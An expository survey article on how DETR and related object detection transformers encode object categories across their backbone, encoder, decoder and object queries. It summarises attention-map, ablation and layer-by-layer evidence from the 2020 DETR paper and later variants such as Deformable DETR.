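# How object detection transformers represent object categories across their layers

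## How a detection transformer turns an image into named objects

Object detection is the task of drawing a box around each object in an image and giving each box a category such as "bus" or "person". A detection transformer does this by passing image features through a transformer, a kind of neural network first developed for machine translation, and outputting all the boxes and categories together as one set. Carion, Massa and colleagues (2020) built the first detection transformer, DETR, at Facebook AI. Its backbone turns pixels into a coarse grid of feature vectors, its encoder updates each vector using information from the others, and its decoder fills a fixed number of slots, each of which ends as one predicted object or as "no object".

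A detection transformer receives an object's category only implicitly, as a pattern of coloured pixels, and outputs it as a list of probabilities. Since 2020, researchers have tried to find out at which layers the category becomes readable and at which layers the detector uses it.

Older detectors such as Faster R-CNN, the standard of comparison in 2020, start from a large number of candidate boxes and then use non-maximum suppression to delete boxes that overlap a higher-scoring one, while DETR needs neither. Carion and colleagues trained DETR on COCO, an image dataset with 80 labelled object categories, 118,000 training images and about seven objects per image. The standard detection score is average precision (AP), which rewards correct categories and accurate boxes together. With a ResNet-50 backbone (a common 50-layer convolutional network), DETR scored 42.0 AP, the same as a strengthened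 Faster R-CNN of similar size. DETR scored higher on large objects (61.1 against 53.4) but lower on small ones (20.5 against 26.6).

### From pixels to image tokens

*The Annotated DETR* (2021), a walk-through of the official code, follows an image 765 pixels high and 911 pixels wide through the model. The backbone shrinks both sides by a factor of 32 and outputs a vector of 2,048 numbers for each cell of a 24 by 29 grid. Each vector depends on much more of the image than its cell's 32 by 32 pixels, because the backbone stacks many convolutions wider than one pixel, each of which mixes neighbouring positions. A bus therefore affects the vectors of cells somewhat outside its outline.

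A 1×1 convolution then applies the same linear map to every cell, reducing its 2,048 numbers to 256. Flattening the 24 × 29 grid gives 696 image tokens, each a vector of length 256. The shapes at each stage, for this input and the standard model, are as follows.

| Stage | Shape | What one vector belongs to |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Input image | 3 × 765 × 911 | a pixel |
| Backbone output | 2048 × 24 × 29 | a grid cell |
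| After projection | 256 × 24 × 29 | a grid cell |
| Each encoder layer, in and out | 696 × 256 | an image token |
| Each decoder layer, in and out | 100 × 256 | an object query |
| Category scores | 100 × 92 | an object query |
| Boxes | 100 × 4 | an object query |

The coarse grid probably explains some of the trouble with small objects, since an object narrower than 32 pixels may have to share a token with whatever is next to it. Carion and colleagues also trained a version with a grid twice as fine in each direction. Its score on small objects rose from 20.5 to 22.5, but the encoder's self-attention required sixteen times as much computation.

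### Attention, heads and positions

Inside the transformer, information passes from one vector to another only by attention. Attention updates a list of vectors x with information from a list of vectors y. Each xᵢ comes with a position vector pᵢ, and each yⱼ with a position vector rⱼ. Three learned matrices A, B and C produce what the literature calls queries, keys and values:

qᵢ = A(xᵢ + pᵢ)  kⱼ = B(yⱼ + rⱼ)  vⱼ = C yⱼ

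The dot product of qᵢ and kⱼ measures how well the two fit. A softmax turns these scores into positive weights that sum to one, and the output for xᵢ is the weighted average of the values:

αᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ / √d′) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ·kₘ / √d′)

outputᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ vⱼ

Here d′ is the length of the query and key vectors. If there were only two tokens, with scaled scores of 2 and 0, the weights would be about 0.88 and 0.12. When x and y are the same list, the operation is self-attention, and otherwise it is cross-attention, in the terms of Fleuret, in *Attention Mechanisms*. (The attention query qᵢ is a passing quantity inside one layer. An object query, further down, is a slot that persists through the whole decoder.)

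Each attention layer in DETR runs eight of these operations in parallel. Each operation is called a head, has its own A, B and C, and works with vectors of length 256 / 8 = 32. The layer joins the eight outputs end to end, multiplies the result by another learned matrix and adds the product to the old xᵢ. Because of this addition, called a residual connection, information already in a token's vector tends to persist unless the layer cancels it. A small feed-forward network then processes each vector separately, expanding it from 256 to 2,048 numbers and reducing it back to 256, again with a residual connection.

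Each of the two steps also includes layer normalisation, which rescales the vector. Carion and colleagues place it after the addition, as does the official code by default. *The Annotated DETR* shows the layer code for an optional variant with normalisation at the start. Anyone who extracts activations from a DETR has to know which variant it uses, because the scale of the vectors differs.

The slides *Transformers in computer vision*, by DETR co-author Zagoruyko, describe two properties of attention. Its computation grows with the square of the number of tokens, and it ignores their order, so shuffling the tokens shuffles the outputs in the same way. Because an image's layout matters, DETR gives every token a fixed position vector of sine and cosine values, half for the row and half for the column, and adds it again at every attention layer. As the formulas above show, position enters the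 queries and keys, and so affects which tokens receive weight, but it does not enter the values, which hold only content.

### Encoder, decoder and object queries

The encoder has six layers of self-attention among the image tokens. Every head in every layer computes a weight for each of the 696 × 696 token pairs (about 484,000), so a token on the front wheel of a bus can take in information from the rear wheel in a single layer. The encoder's output has the same shape as its input, and token 300 still corresponds to grid cell 300, so researchers can map what they find in a token back to its place in the image.

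The decoder also has six layers and works on 100 object queries. Carion and colleagues set this number well above what a typical image needs. COCO images contain about seven objects on average, and no training image contains more than 63. In each decoder layer, the queries first exchange information by self-attention, then gather information from the encoder's output by cross-attention, with queries as x and image tokens as y. A feed-forward network then processes each query separately. The decoder handles all 100 queries in parallel, whereas the original translation transformer produced its words one at a time.

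All six decoder layers receive the same final encoder output, and none of them changes it. So if a category can be read from an image token, that information came from the backbone or the encoder.

### The class head

After the last decoder layer, two prediction heads convert each query's vector into a box and a set of class probabilities. A three-layer network computes the box as four numbers between 0 and 1 (centre coordinates, height and width, relative to the image). The class head is a single linear layer followed by a softmax. The linear layer holds one weight vector per category and takes the dot product of each with the query's vector. These dot products are the logits, which the softmax converts into probabilities.

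Suppose that vectors had three numbers instead of 256, and that only "bus", "person" and "no object" were on offer. A query ends with the vector (2, 0, 1). The weights are (1, 0, 1) for "bus", (0, 1, 0) for "person" and (0.5, 0, 0) for "no object". The logits are then

- bus: 2×1 + 0×0 + 1×1 = 3
- person: 2×0 + 0×1 + 1×0 = 0
- no object: 2×0.5 + 0×0 + 1×0 = 1

Exponentiating gives about 20.1, 1 and 2.7, and dividing by their sum gives probabilities of 0.84, 0.04 and 0.11. The slot reports a bus.

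The real head has 92 outputs, although COCO has only 80 object categories. Nitta (2023), in *Object Detection with DETR*, an annotated copy of the official demonstration notebook, explains that COCO numbers its categories from 1 to 90 with gaps, so the code allots 91 places and adds one for "no object". The notebook then keeps only slots in which some real category has a probability above 0.7, a threshold the toy bus would pass.

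To compute AP, Carion and colleagues replaced each slot's top prediction, when it was "no object", with the next category in the ranking, using that category's own low probability. This raised AP by 2 points compared with discarding the empty slots, so at least some of the queries that end as "no object" hold usable category information.

### Training: one object, one query

Nothing in the architecture assigns a given query to a given object. Training has to do that, and it does so afresh for each image. DETR's loss first pads the list of annotated objects with "no object" entries until it has 100 items. It then looks for the one-to-one pairing of annotations and predictions with the lowest total cost. For a real object with category c, the cost of pairing it with a particular query is

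cost = −p(c) + box loss

where p(c) is the probability that the query's class head gives to the right category. Pairing a query with a "no object" entry costs nothing. The box loss combines the distance between the coordinates (weight 5) with a measure of how badly the two boxes overlap (weight 2). The Hungarian algorithm, a method from 1955 for assignment problems, finds the cheapest pairing exactly.

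Once the pairing is fixed, training lowers a second quantity, the Hungarian loss. Each matched query contributes −log p(c) plus its box loss, and each unmatched query contributes −log p(no object). The no-object term is scaled down by a factor of ten because unmatched queries far outnumber matched ones.

Suppose an image contains one bus and two queries both predict it. The first gives "bus" a probability of 0.9 and has a box loss of 0.3, so its cost is −0.6. The second gives 0.8 with a box loss of 0.4, for a cost of −0.4. The first is matched to the bus because its cost is lower. The second gets the target "no object", like the 98 other queries, and training now pushes its "bus" probability down, although its prediction was nearly as good. This is why DETR does not need non-maximum suppression. It also makes "no object" an ambiguous label for anyone studying the queries, because it covers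 both queries that gathered information about nothing in particular and queries that gathered information about a bus but were not matched to it. A classifier trained on the second kind might well recover the bus.

Carion and colleagues apply this loss after each of the six decoder layers. They found the losses on the first five layers, called auxiliary losses, especially helpful for getting the right number of objects of each category. All six layers share one set of prediction heads and the layer normalisation before them. Intel's documentation for a DETR implementation lists an optional set of logits and boxes for each decoder layer, in addition to the final ones. Matching is also done separately for each layer, so a query may be matched to the bus after layer 2 and to no object after layer 6.

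The auxiliary losses strongly affect what can be learned from the decoder's middle layers. Applying the class head to a query after layer 3 is reasonable because these losses train layer 3's output for this use. It would be less reasonable in a detector trained without them. Hugging Face's *DETR*, a documentation page for a widely used software library, describes a version of the model in which the auxiliary losses are off by default.

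The original DETR has no class head on the encoder's image tokens and applies no category loss after any encoder layer. Category errors affect the encoder during training only through gradients that pass back from the decoder through cross-attention. These gradients train the encoder to produce tokens from which the decoder can predict a category, but they do not require that any single token be classifiable by itself or that the class head produce a sensible prediction when applied to one. This argument does not apply to several later detectors, which put category heads on the encoder.

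### Where a category can enter a query

An object query has two components, a position vector and a content vector, but the term is used loosely. Carion and colleagues give the name "object queries" to 100 learned vectors that serve as the position vectors, the pᵢ of the attention formula. The content vectors, the xᵢ that the layers update and the heads classify, are a separate set of 100, which the paper's appendix describes as "initially set to zero". *The Annotated DETR* shows that the official implementation gives the decoder a block of zeros as input and adds the learned vectors only inside the attention layers. OpenMMLab's *Source code for mmdet.models.detectors.detr*, adapted from the official implementation, also fills the content with zeros and copies the same learned vectors for every image in the batch.

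In the first decoder layer's self-attention, the attention queries and keys come from the learned vectors, but the values come from the content, which is zero. Their weighted average is therefore also zero. (Bias terms in the code turn this into a constant, but it is the same for all 100 slots and every image.) The step does so little that Carion and colleagues note it can be skipped. The query first receives information from the image in the next step, cross-attention, where the values are the encoder's output.

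All information about a particular image, including its object categories, must therefore enter the queries through cross-attention. From the second layer on, the values in self-attention are no longer empty, so a query can also receive image information indirectly, from other queries that gathered it in earlier layers. The learned vectors may contribute general expectations, such as that large boxes in the middle of a photograph often contain people, but after training they are the same for every image, so they cannot determine whether an object in a particular image is a bus or a lorry.

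The short demonstration model in Nitta's notebook instead uses the learned vectors as the content itself, so the first self-attention has something to average. The conclusion still holds there, because those vectors are also fixed, but it does not hold for every successor of DETR. *Object Detection with Transformers* (Shehzadi, Hashmi and colleagues, 2023) reviews 21 modifications of DETR, many of them aimed at its slow training and its weakness on small objects, including some that change what a query is at the start. Efficient-DETR, for example, selects its queries with a top-k module. When a detector takes the starting content from the encoder's output, a query can contain category information before the decoder runs.

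Category information reaches the query through cross-attention, but the architecture doesn't determine what form it arrives in. A token in the middle of a bus may already encode "bus" in a form that the query only has to copy. Or the tokens may encode windows, wheels and a flat red side, which the decoder's feed-forward networks combine into the category over several layers. The experiments on these models are largely about which of these happens.

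The backbone's training gives some reason to expect that the grid vectors already carry a good deal of category information when they enter encoder layer 1. Carion and colleagues started with a ResNet-50 trained to classify photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of images labelled by category, and removed its final classification layer. That linear layer had to name the category from the average of the grid vectors over the image, and the vectors were trained only to make this possible.

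It is less clear how much of the backbone's category information from ImageNet survives in the tokens. Training on COCO changed the backbone's later stages, at a tenth of the transformer's learning rate, while the earliest layers stayed frozen. The projection from 2,048 to 256 numbers could discard some of the information. The ImageNet classifier also used an average over the whole picture, so a single cell may not be enough to identify the object it covers, especially in a street scene with a dozen objects.

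### Decodable, causally used, and where

Statements such as "the encoder represents categories" combine several claims that need different evidence. Two of these are that a category is decodable at a layer and that it is causally used there, and neither implies the other. A category is decodable at a layer if a simple classifier can predict it from the activations there. It is causally used at that layer if removing or replacing the information there changes the model's output.

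In the toy example, a query can carry information about buses that the class head doesn't use. We can add a fourth number to the query that is 1 when the object is a bus and 0 otherwise, making its vector (2, 0, 1, 1), and set every category's weight on that number to zero. A classifier trained on these vectors would identify buses perfectly from the fourth number alone, but setting the fourth number to zero leaves the class head's probabilities at 0.84, 0.04 and 0.11. The head does use the third number, which also carries information about buses. Setting that number to zero changes the logits to 2, 0 and 1 and lowers the probability of "bus" from 0.84 to 0.67.

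The test takes more work in the middle of a network, because a value that the next layer doesn't use may matter three layers later. The investigator has to change the activation, run the rest of the model and compare the outputs. Failure to decode a category is also weak evidence that it is absent, since it may be encoded in a form too complex for a simple classifier, and a later layer may simplify it.

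Category information can sit in the image tokens or in the object queries. At the end of the decoder it must be in the queries, because the class head computes the category from the query's vector alone. For every earlier stage, researchers have to measure where it is, and the two places need different measurements. To test the tokens, they must decide which of the 696 count as "bus", and an annotated box always includes some road and sky. Testing the queries requires matching each object to a query, and that pairing can still change before the last layer.

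Researchers have studied these models with several methods. An attention map displays the weights αᵢⱼ of a head or layer as a heat map over the image. Attribution scores each pixel or token by its contribution to one chosen output, such as the "bus" logit of one query. Reading predictions layer by layer means applying the prediction heads to the queries after each decoder layer to see which categories they predict. Feature inversion trains a second network to reconstruct the input image from the model's intermediate activations. Ablation disables part of a trained model and measures how much performance drops. A probe is a small classifier trained on a frozen model's activations to test what information can be decoded from them. A feature dictionary rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list, in the hope that some correspond to recognisable things.

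These methods support different claims. Probes, feature inversion and layer-by-layer predictions show what information is present at a layer. Ablation tests whether the detector uses that information, though often crudely. AP depends on both categories and boxes, so a drop in AP after ablation may come from wrong categories or only from worse boxes. Attention maps show less than they appear to. A weight αᵢⱼ gives token j's share of the average, but any category information is in the value vⱼ, which the map leaves out. A query that puts most of its weight on the front of a bus may be receiving category information from there, or only the position of an edge for its box.

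## What the 2020 DETR paper found in its own layers

When Carion and colleagues introduced DETR, they also gave the first account of what its layers do. They wrote that the encoder seems to separate the objects in an image from one another, and they hypothesised that the decoder then attends to each object's extremities, such as heads and legs, to determine its category and boundary.

"End-to-End Object Detection with Transformers" presents attention maps for a handful of images, AP scores after each decoder layer, and AP scores for models trained with parts missing. None of these results measures categories separately from boxes, so they are only indirect evidence of how the layers represent categories.

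### Separating objects in the encoder

An instance is one particular object, so two giraffes are two instances of one category. To see whether the encoder distinguishes instances, Carion and colleagues chose a few points in a validation image and plotted the last encoder layer's self-attention weights from each point to the rest of the image. They concluded that the encoder can separate instances, which probably makes the decoder's task easier.

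A model can separate instances without representing their categories. Tokens on the same animal could give each other high attention weights because they share a colour or lie inside one outline. The attention map would look much the same whether the tokens encoded "giraffe" or only that these patches belong together.

In *Investigating the Robustness and Properties of Detection Transformers (DETR) Toward Difficult Images*, Zou, Zhang and Wijaya (2023) plotted the encoder's attention from one point in a photograph of a cat as they added impulse noise (random extreme pixel values). At first the attention covered the cat. As the noise increased, it shrank to the area around the point, and they attribute DETR's loss of precision on noisy images to this narrowing. But the noise also damages the backbone's output, so the narrower attention may be a result of the failure rather than its cause.

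Carion and colleagues also trained models with different numbers of encoder layers, keeping six decoder layers in each. AP50 in the table is a version of AP in which rougher boxes count as correct.

| Encoder layers | AP | AP50 | Small objects | Medium objects | Large objects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 36.7 | 57.4 | 16.8 | 39.6 | 54.2 |
| 3 | 40.1 | 60.6 | 18.5 | 43.8 | 58.6 |
| 6 | 40.6 | 61.6 | 19.9 | 44.3 | 60.2 |
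| 12 | 41.6 | 62.1 | 19.8 | 44.9 | 61.9 |

Removing the encoder lowers AP by 3.9 points overall and by 6.0 points on large objects. (The six-layer model in this comparison scores 40.6 rather than 42.0 because these models had 300 passes over the training images instead of 500.) "End-to-End Object Detection with Transformers" suggests that the encoder separates objects by using information from the whole scene. The larger loss on large objects fits this, since a large object covers many tokens that the model has to connect.

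The model without an encoder still reaches 90 per cent of the six-layer model's AP. Its decoder works directly on the backbone's projected grid vectors, so a backbone and a decoder can learn to detect and name most objects by themselves. Each model in the table was trained separately, and the one without an encoder could adapt its backbone and decoder to compensate. The table shows what training can achieve with a given number of layers, not how much the full model's encoder contributes to categories. To find out what a trained layer contributes, researchers have to damage it in the finished model, as a group did in 2025.

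In another retrained model, Carion and colleagues removed the position vectors from the encoder but kept them in the decoder, and AP fell by only 1.3 points, to 39.3. This small drop casts some doubt on how much of the separation between similar objects happens in the encoder. Without positions, two tokens with identical content leave the encoder identical, so one might expect a larger loss if separating similar objects were the encoder's main contribution. Perhaps the backbone's vectors differ enough from place to place, or perhaps the decoder does part of the separation.

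Meng, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional DETR for Fast Training Convergence*, provide more direct evidence that the decoder does some of the separating of instances. Their detector computes each cross-attention weight from two dot products, one comparing content and one comparing positions, so they could plot the two parts separately. For a query on one of two cows, the content part highlighted similar regions on both animals, and the position part filtered out the wrong regions. In this model, the encoder's output for the two cows was still similar enough for a match on content to confuse them. However, this detector differs from the original DETR and was trained for only 50 epochs (passes over the training images). The original's longer training may separate instances better.

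### Extremities, interiors and categories

Carion and colleagues plotted the decoder's cross-attention weights for each query that predicted an object, using the version of DETR with the finer grid. Most of the weight was on heads, legs and other extremities. They hypothesized that once the encoder has separated the instances, "the decoder only needs to attend to the extremities" to extract the class and the boundaries.

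The boundary half of the hypothesis is easy to understand. An object's leftmost, rightmost, highest and lowest points determine its box, so a query predicting the box should take information from there. It is less clear why a hoof should be a good place to find the category, and the maps fit three explanations. After six layers of self-attention, the token on the hoof may contain information about the whole giraffe, including its category. The query may instead get the category from tokens on the giraffe's body, which it gives smaller weights, or may already have it from an earlier decoder layer.

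Meng and colleagues compared attention maps from the original DETR after 50 and 500 epochs of training, using only the part of the attention score that depends on each token's position. After 50 epochs, the maps for the left and right edges did not highlight those edges, but after 500 epochs the maps highlighted all four extremities well. This supports the observation that DETR attends to extremities, at least after long training, and links that attention to locating bounding boxes.

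They display five of the eight cross-attention heads in their own detector. Four concentrate on the top, bottom, left and right of the object, and the fifth on a small region inside the box. The remaining three heads duplicate the top, the bottom and the inner region. They suggest that the inner region's representation "might already encode enough information for object classification". If so, the category comes from the interior, and the extremities help predict the box. But they inferred the inner head's role from its attention map and did not disable the head to test whether classification got worse.

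Zhang, Song and colleagues (2023) came to a similar view in *Decoupled DETR* by giving a detector two copies of the decoder, one for categories and one for boxes. The box decoder attended more to the object's edges. In a later design, the two branches shared self-attention but had separate cross-attention. The attention maps showed the same contrast, with the category branch giving more weight to the whole object and especially to its salient region. *Decoupled DETR* illustrates this with four randomly chosen COCO images, averaging the weights of eight attention heads.

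These results count against the idea that the extremities are the natural source of both kinds of information, but they are weaker evidence about the original DETR, where one query has to serve both tasks. A decoder trained only for categories may attend to the interior because its training doesn't reward finding edges. Zhang and colleagues gained only 0.5 AP from separating the decoders completely (41.7 to 42.2) and 1.4 AP from separating the cross-attention alone, so a query that serves both tasks evidently performs nearly as well. *Box-DETR* (2023) describes a mixed pattern in another variant, whose learned attention points fall on the extremities of the box and some salient parts of the object.

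### From the first decoder layer to the last

The auxiliary losses let Carion and colleagues score a trained model's predictions after each decoder layer without retraining it. AP rose after every layer, by 8.2 points between the first and the last. The model's final AP is 42.0, so it must have been about 34 after the first decoder layer, when each query had received information from the image only once.

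AP can rise even when no predicted category changes, so the rise doesn't necessarily mean that the model classifies objects better. A prediction counts as correct only if it has the right category and its box overlaps the annotated box enough. The measure of overlap is intersection over union, the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. COCO's AP averages the score over ten overlap thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, while AP50 uses only 0.5 and AP75 only 0.75.

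Suppose a bus has an annotated box of 100 by 100 pixels, and the predicted box is the right size but 20 pixels too far to the right. The boxes share 8,000 pixels and together cover 12,000, for an overlap of 0.67, which passes four of the ten thresholds. If a later layer reduces the error to 5 pixels, the overlap becomes 9,500 / 10,500, or 0.90, and passes nine. The bus now contributes more to AP, although the model classified it as a bus both times.

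Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Your Trained DETRs with Box Refinement*, estimated how much box and category errors each lower DETR's AP at the last layer. They matched the trained model's predictions to the annotated objects, then corrected either the boxes or the categories. Correcting the boxes raised AP by 24.8 points, compared with only 3.7 for the categories. The matching may favour predictions that already have the right category, which would make category errors look rarer than they are, but the gap is large. They also added a small network that adjusts DETR's boxes but not its categories, which raised AP from 42.0 to 44.4.

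The box loss also matters a good deal during training. When Carion and colleagues trained a DETR with the category loss but without the part of the box loss that measures overlap, AP fell by 4.8 points, more than it fell without the encoder.

But better boxes alone probably do not explain the whole 8.2-point gain. When Chen and colleagues adjusted the boxes, AP75 rose by 3.3 points and AP50 by only 0.9, as expected if most boxes were already roughly right. Between DETR's first and last decoder layers, AP50 rose by 9.5 points, more than AP itself, so the later layers must do more than make small adjustments to boxes. They may correct categories, find objects that the first layer missed, move badly placed boxes, or remove duplicates.

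Carion and colleagues tested for duplicates by applying non-maximum suppression to each decoder layer's predictions. This improved the first layer's predictions, helped less at later layers, and slightly lowered AP at the last ones, where it deleted correct boxes. The result fits the architecture, because the queries can't use self-attention to suppress duplicates until the second decoder layer. Part of the gain in AP across layers therefore comes from selecting one query for each object, when several queries may already represent its category.

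Later work describes this process in more detail. *DAC-DETR*, by Hu, Sun and colleagues, reports that cross-attention tends to gather several queries around one object, while self-attention disperses them. *EASE-DETR*, by Gao, Sun and colleagues (2024), describes how some queries compete from very close starting scores, so the leading one has to extend its lead over several layers. A study of how categories develop would have to track the class predictions themselves, as researchers have done in later detectors since 2023. Even then, a losing query may still encode the category.

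In *Efficient DETR* (2021), retraining DETR with two fewer decoder layers lowered AP by about 9.3 points, while retraining it with two fewer encoder layers lowered AP by 1.7. In the trained model that Carion and colleagues examined, stopping after the first of six decoder layers lowered AP by only 8.2 points. The training set-ups may differ, so the comparison is rough, but a model trained with four decoder layers clearly differs from a six-layer model read after its fourth. *Efficient DETR* attributes the decoder's greater sensitivity mainly to the auxiliary loss, which the encoder layers lack, so the larger drop from removing decoder layers is poor evidence that the decoder holds more category information.

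Carion and colleagues also trained a model with only attention in its encoder and decoder, without the feed-forward networks, and it scored 2.3 AP lower than the full model. A detector can therefore learn to classify most objects without these networks, although the full model may well use them to combine features such as windows and wheels into a representation of a bus.

### What an object query stands for

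Each object query has its own learned vector, so a query could in principle specialise in, say, buses, or small objects in the upper left corner. To find out, Carion and colleagues plotted all the boxes that 20 of the queries predicted on COCO's 5,000 validation images, placing a point at each box's centre. They coloured the points green for small boxes, red for large horizontal ones and blue for large vertical ones. Each query favoured certain areas and box sizes, usually several combinations of them, and almost all queries also predicted boxes that covered the whole image.

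*DECO* (2023), which describes a convolutional detector that also uses object queries, repeated the plot for both models and found that slots in both specialise by area and box size. In DETR, however, the points for small boxes showed no clear spatial order within a slot, so slots seem less tied to particular areas for small objects.

The plots don't show categories, so they cannot rule out that slots specialise by category. To test this, Carion and colleagues made a synthetic image with 24 giraffes, although no COCO training image contains more than 13. DETR found all 24, and they concluded that there is "no strong class-specialization in each object query". Each slot can output only one object, so at least 24 slots must be able to output "giraffe". If the model had divided its 100 slots among COCO's 80 categories, most categories would have had only one.

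A further test in the paper's appendix repeated one picture of an object on a 10 by 10 grid, masked some of the cells at random, and counted how many of the visible objects DETR found, using 100 different masks. Results were similar across the categories tested. DETR found every object when up to 50 were visible, but missed more as the number rose, and found only 30 on average when all 100 were visible. So at least 50 of DETR's 100 slots can report the same category. The paper notes that such grids are far from anything in the training data, and that the test can't separate the effect of the strange image from the effect of the number of objects. This caveat matters more for the failures than for the successes, since finding 50 objects of the same category is enough to rule out one slot per category.

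A slot that can report any category may still report some of them more often. Zou and colleagues counted confident predictions (above 0.8) on COCO's validation images and found that a single slot made 7.5 per cent of them, where an equal division would give each slot 1 per cent. This was slot 71 in the ResNet-50 model and slot 68 in the model with the deeper ResNet-101 backbone. Both contributed a large share of the aeroplanes, trains, cats and bears but a smaller share of the people. (The text prints the same threshold, "< 40%", for both groups, probably by mistake, so the size of the preference is uncertain.)

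Both slots also tended to predict medium to large boxes near the centre of the image, which may explain their apparent specialisation by category. Trains and bears often fill the middle of a photograph, while people appear at every size and position. Testing this explanation would require comparing objects of different categories with similar boxes, which Zou and colleagues did not do. When they masked the main slot's output in the ResNet-101 model, AP fell from 43.5 to 36.7. The masking came after the decoder had finished suppressing duplicates, so the other slots could not replace the missing predictions. The drop therefore measures how often the model uses the slot, and doesn't show that other slots couldn't have found the same objects.

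Evidence from another task also suggests that queries are tied more to position than to category. *YOLOPose V2* (2023) describes a model that detects objects and estimates their orientation in space with only 20 queries, few enough to examine one by one. All but two queries correlated only weakly with object category, and the correlation with the object's place on a 4 by 4 grid was stronger. Some detectors designed after DETR build position into the queries. *DAB-DETR* (2022), for example, replaces the learned query vectors with box coordinates, so each query starts from a position and a size.

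Queries can specialise by category when the training targets encourage it. *RbA* (2022) examines a model that assigns a category to every pixel of a street scene. During training, each category in the image has one map covering all its pixels, and the matching step pairs that map with one query. After training, individual queries had specialised in individual categories and resembled independent yes-or-no classifiers. DETR's training does not pair each category with a single query, since an image with seven people needs seven queries for "person". DETR's queries therefore probably lack strong category specialisation because of the detection task and its matching rule, rather than because of a general property of object queries.

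Some later studies remove queries. *Interpreting DETR with Respect to Object Queries* deletes the queries that are least active during validation. According to its abstract, removing 10 per cent of these inactive queries shortened validation by 3.3 per cent and saved 36.25 billion floating-point operations. That saving probably covers many images, because Carion and colleagues report that DETR uses 86 billion operations per image, most of them outside the decoder. In *Redundant Queries in DETR-Based 3D Detection Methods*, Xu, Wu and colleagues argue that 3D detectors also have redundant queries.

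The deletion study fits the finding that DETR uses its slots unevenly, but it neither supports nor contradicts the finding on category specialisation. Its abstract contains no accuracy figure and no claim about categories. A query may be inactive because it responds mainly to an unusual position, an unusual box size or a rare category, or because a neighbouring query usually detects the object instead. Inactivity also depends on the images. In *YOLOPose V2*, three of the 20 queries matched no object in the test set, but all 20 matched objects in the training set. Comparing AP for each category before and after the deletion, with objects grouped by size and position, would show whether the deleted queries had specialised in particular categories.

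## Detectors from 2020 on that read categories from the encoder

The original DETR's training does not require an encoder token to identify an object. Several later detectors added this requirement, mostly because DETR needed 500 epochs of training and its decoder had to find each object from scratch. A rough prediction read directly from the image tokens gives the decoder a better starting point or replaces the decoder. Applying a loss to the encoder's output also changes what that output has to contain.

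### Detection without a decoder

Sun, Cao and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking Transformer-based Set Prediction for Object Detection*, traced DETR's slow training mainly to cross-attention. They found that its attention weights were still becoming more concentrated after 100 epochs. Their encoder-only DETR removes the decoder and sends every image token to a prediction head, which outputs a category (or "no object") and a box centred relative to the token's position. The 765 by 911 image described earlier would give 696 predictions instead of 100. The Hungarian loss pairs these predictions with the annotated objects, as in DETR.

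The encoder-only model performed as well as the original DETR overall, but it was clearly better on small objects and worse on large ones. Sun and colleagues suggest that a large object covers too many tokens that could be matched to it, or that a single feature map does not suit objects of all sizes.

So an encoder can produce tokens from which a head reads categories, at no overall cost in AP, if training asks for it.

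However, the loss matches each bus to a single token and trains every other token on the bus to predict "no object". A map of this head's "bus" scores would ideally show one bright cell per bus, although the neighbouring tokens may well contain information about the bus too.

Sun and colleagues built two detectors on this idea, TSP-FCOS and TSP-RCNN, which select candidates before the encoder. TSP-FCOS takes feature maps at several resolutions, scores each position for objectness (the chance that it belongs to an object of any category), and passes the 700 best to the encoder. TSP-RCNN takes 700 candidate boxes from a proposal network like the one in Faster R-CNN. In both, the candidates exchange information in the encoder, and a head then reads a category and a box from each. After 36 epochs of training, TSP-FCOS scored 43.1 AP and TSP-RCNN scored 43.8, compared with 43.3 for the finer-grid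 DETR after 500 epochs.

Neither detector has auxiliary losses on its encoder layers, because Sun and colleagues found that the models did better without them. Training therefore makes categories readable after the last encoder layer but does not directly require this of earlier layers.

### Which tokens a query can read

Zhu, Su and colleagues (2020), in *Deformable DETR*, kept the decoder and changed the attention. Ordinary attention starts training with nearly equal weights on all tokens, and its quadratic cost rules out fine grids. In deformable attention, each query reads only a few sampled points:

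1. The query has a reference point p, a position in the image.
2. A linear layer turns the query's vector into a few offsets Δpₖ for each head and a weight Aₖ for each offset. A softmax makes each head's weights sum to one.
3. The layer reads the feature map x at each point p + Δpₖ. These points usually fall between grid cells, so it interpolates between the nearest tokens.
4. The head's output is the weighted average of what it read, after a learned value matrix C:

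output = Σₖ Aₖ C x(p + Δpₖ)

In deformable attention, the query's vector determines both which points to sample and how much weight each one gets. The formula has no keys, so a point on a bus can't gain weight because its content matches the query, as a token can in ordinary attention.

In the basic Deformable DETR, the queries start from learned vectors that are the same for every image, so each query's first cross-attention always samples the same relative positions with the same weights. The sampling can respond to the image only from the second decoder layer on. A map of the first layer's weights therefore gives no information about how the model recognises a particular bus.

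Sampling takes little enough compute that Deformable DETR can use several feature maps at once. It takes three from the backbone, with cells 8, 16 and 32 pixels wide, and adds a fourth with cells of 64 pixels. For the example image, these grids measure 96 × 114, 48 × 57, 24 × 29 and 12 × 15, or 14,556 tokens in all. Ordinary self-attention over these tokens would need about 212 million weights per head. With eight heads, four maps and four points per head on each map, a deformable layer samples 128 points for each query. Each point blends at most four tokens, so a query draws on at most 512 of the 14,556 tokens in one layer.

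The encoder uses the same operation, with each token as its own reference point. In the original DETR, a token on the front wheel of a bus could receive information from the whole image in one layer. Here it cannot, and it may need several layers to receive information from distant parts of the image. A bus also covers tokens on all four maps, so anyone probing this encoder for categories has to choose a map as well as a position.

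Deformable DETR scored 43.8 AP after 50 epochs, compared with 35.3 for the finer-grid DETR after the same number of epochs. On small objects, the scores were 26.4 and 15.2. Zhu and colleagues also plotted the points that the last decoder layer sampled. These points were spread over the whole object, whereas the original DETR's attention had concentrated on extremities.

### Scoring every token and keeping the best

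The basic Deformable DETR has no prediction head on its encoder. Zhu and colleagues added one in a variant they call two-stage, and later detectors adapted the mechanism, which works as follows:

1. After the last encoder layer, a head gives every image token a box and one or more class scores.
2. Each token receives a single objectness score. If the head scores many categories, this is the highest of them.
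3. The model keeps the k tokens with the highest objectness.
4. The boxes of these tokens, their vectors, or both become the starting state of the decoder's queries.

In an example with four tokens and k = 2, a token in the middle of a bus scores 0.7 for "bus" and 0.1 for "person". A token at the rear of the bus scores 0.3 and 0.1, one on a pedestrian 0.1 and 0.6, and one on the road 0.05 for both. Their objectness scores are 0.7, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.05, so the model keeps the token in the middle of the bus and the one on the pedestrian. The model doesn't pass the label "bus" to the query, so any category information that reaches the query at this point has to be in the token's vector or, more weakly, in the shape of its box.

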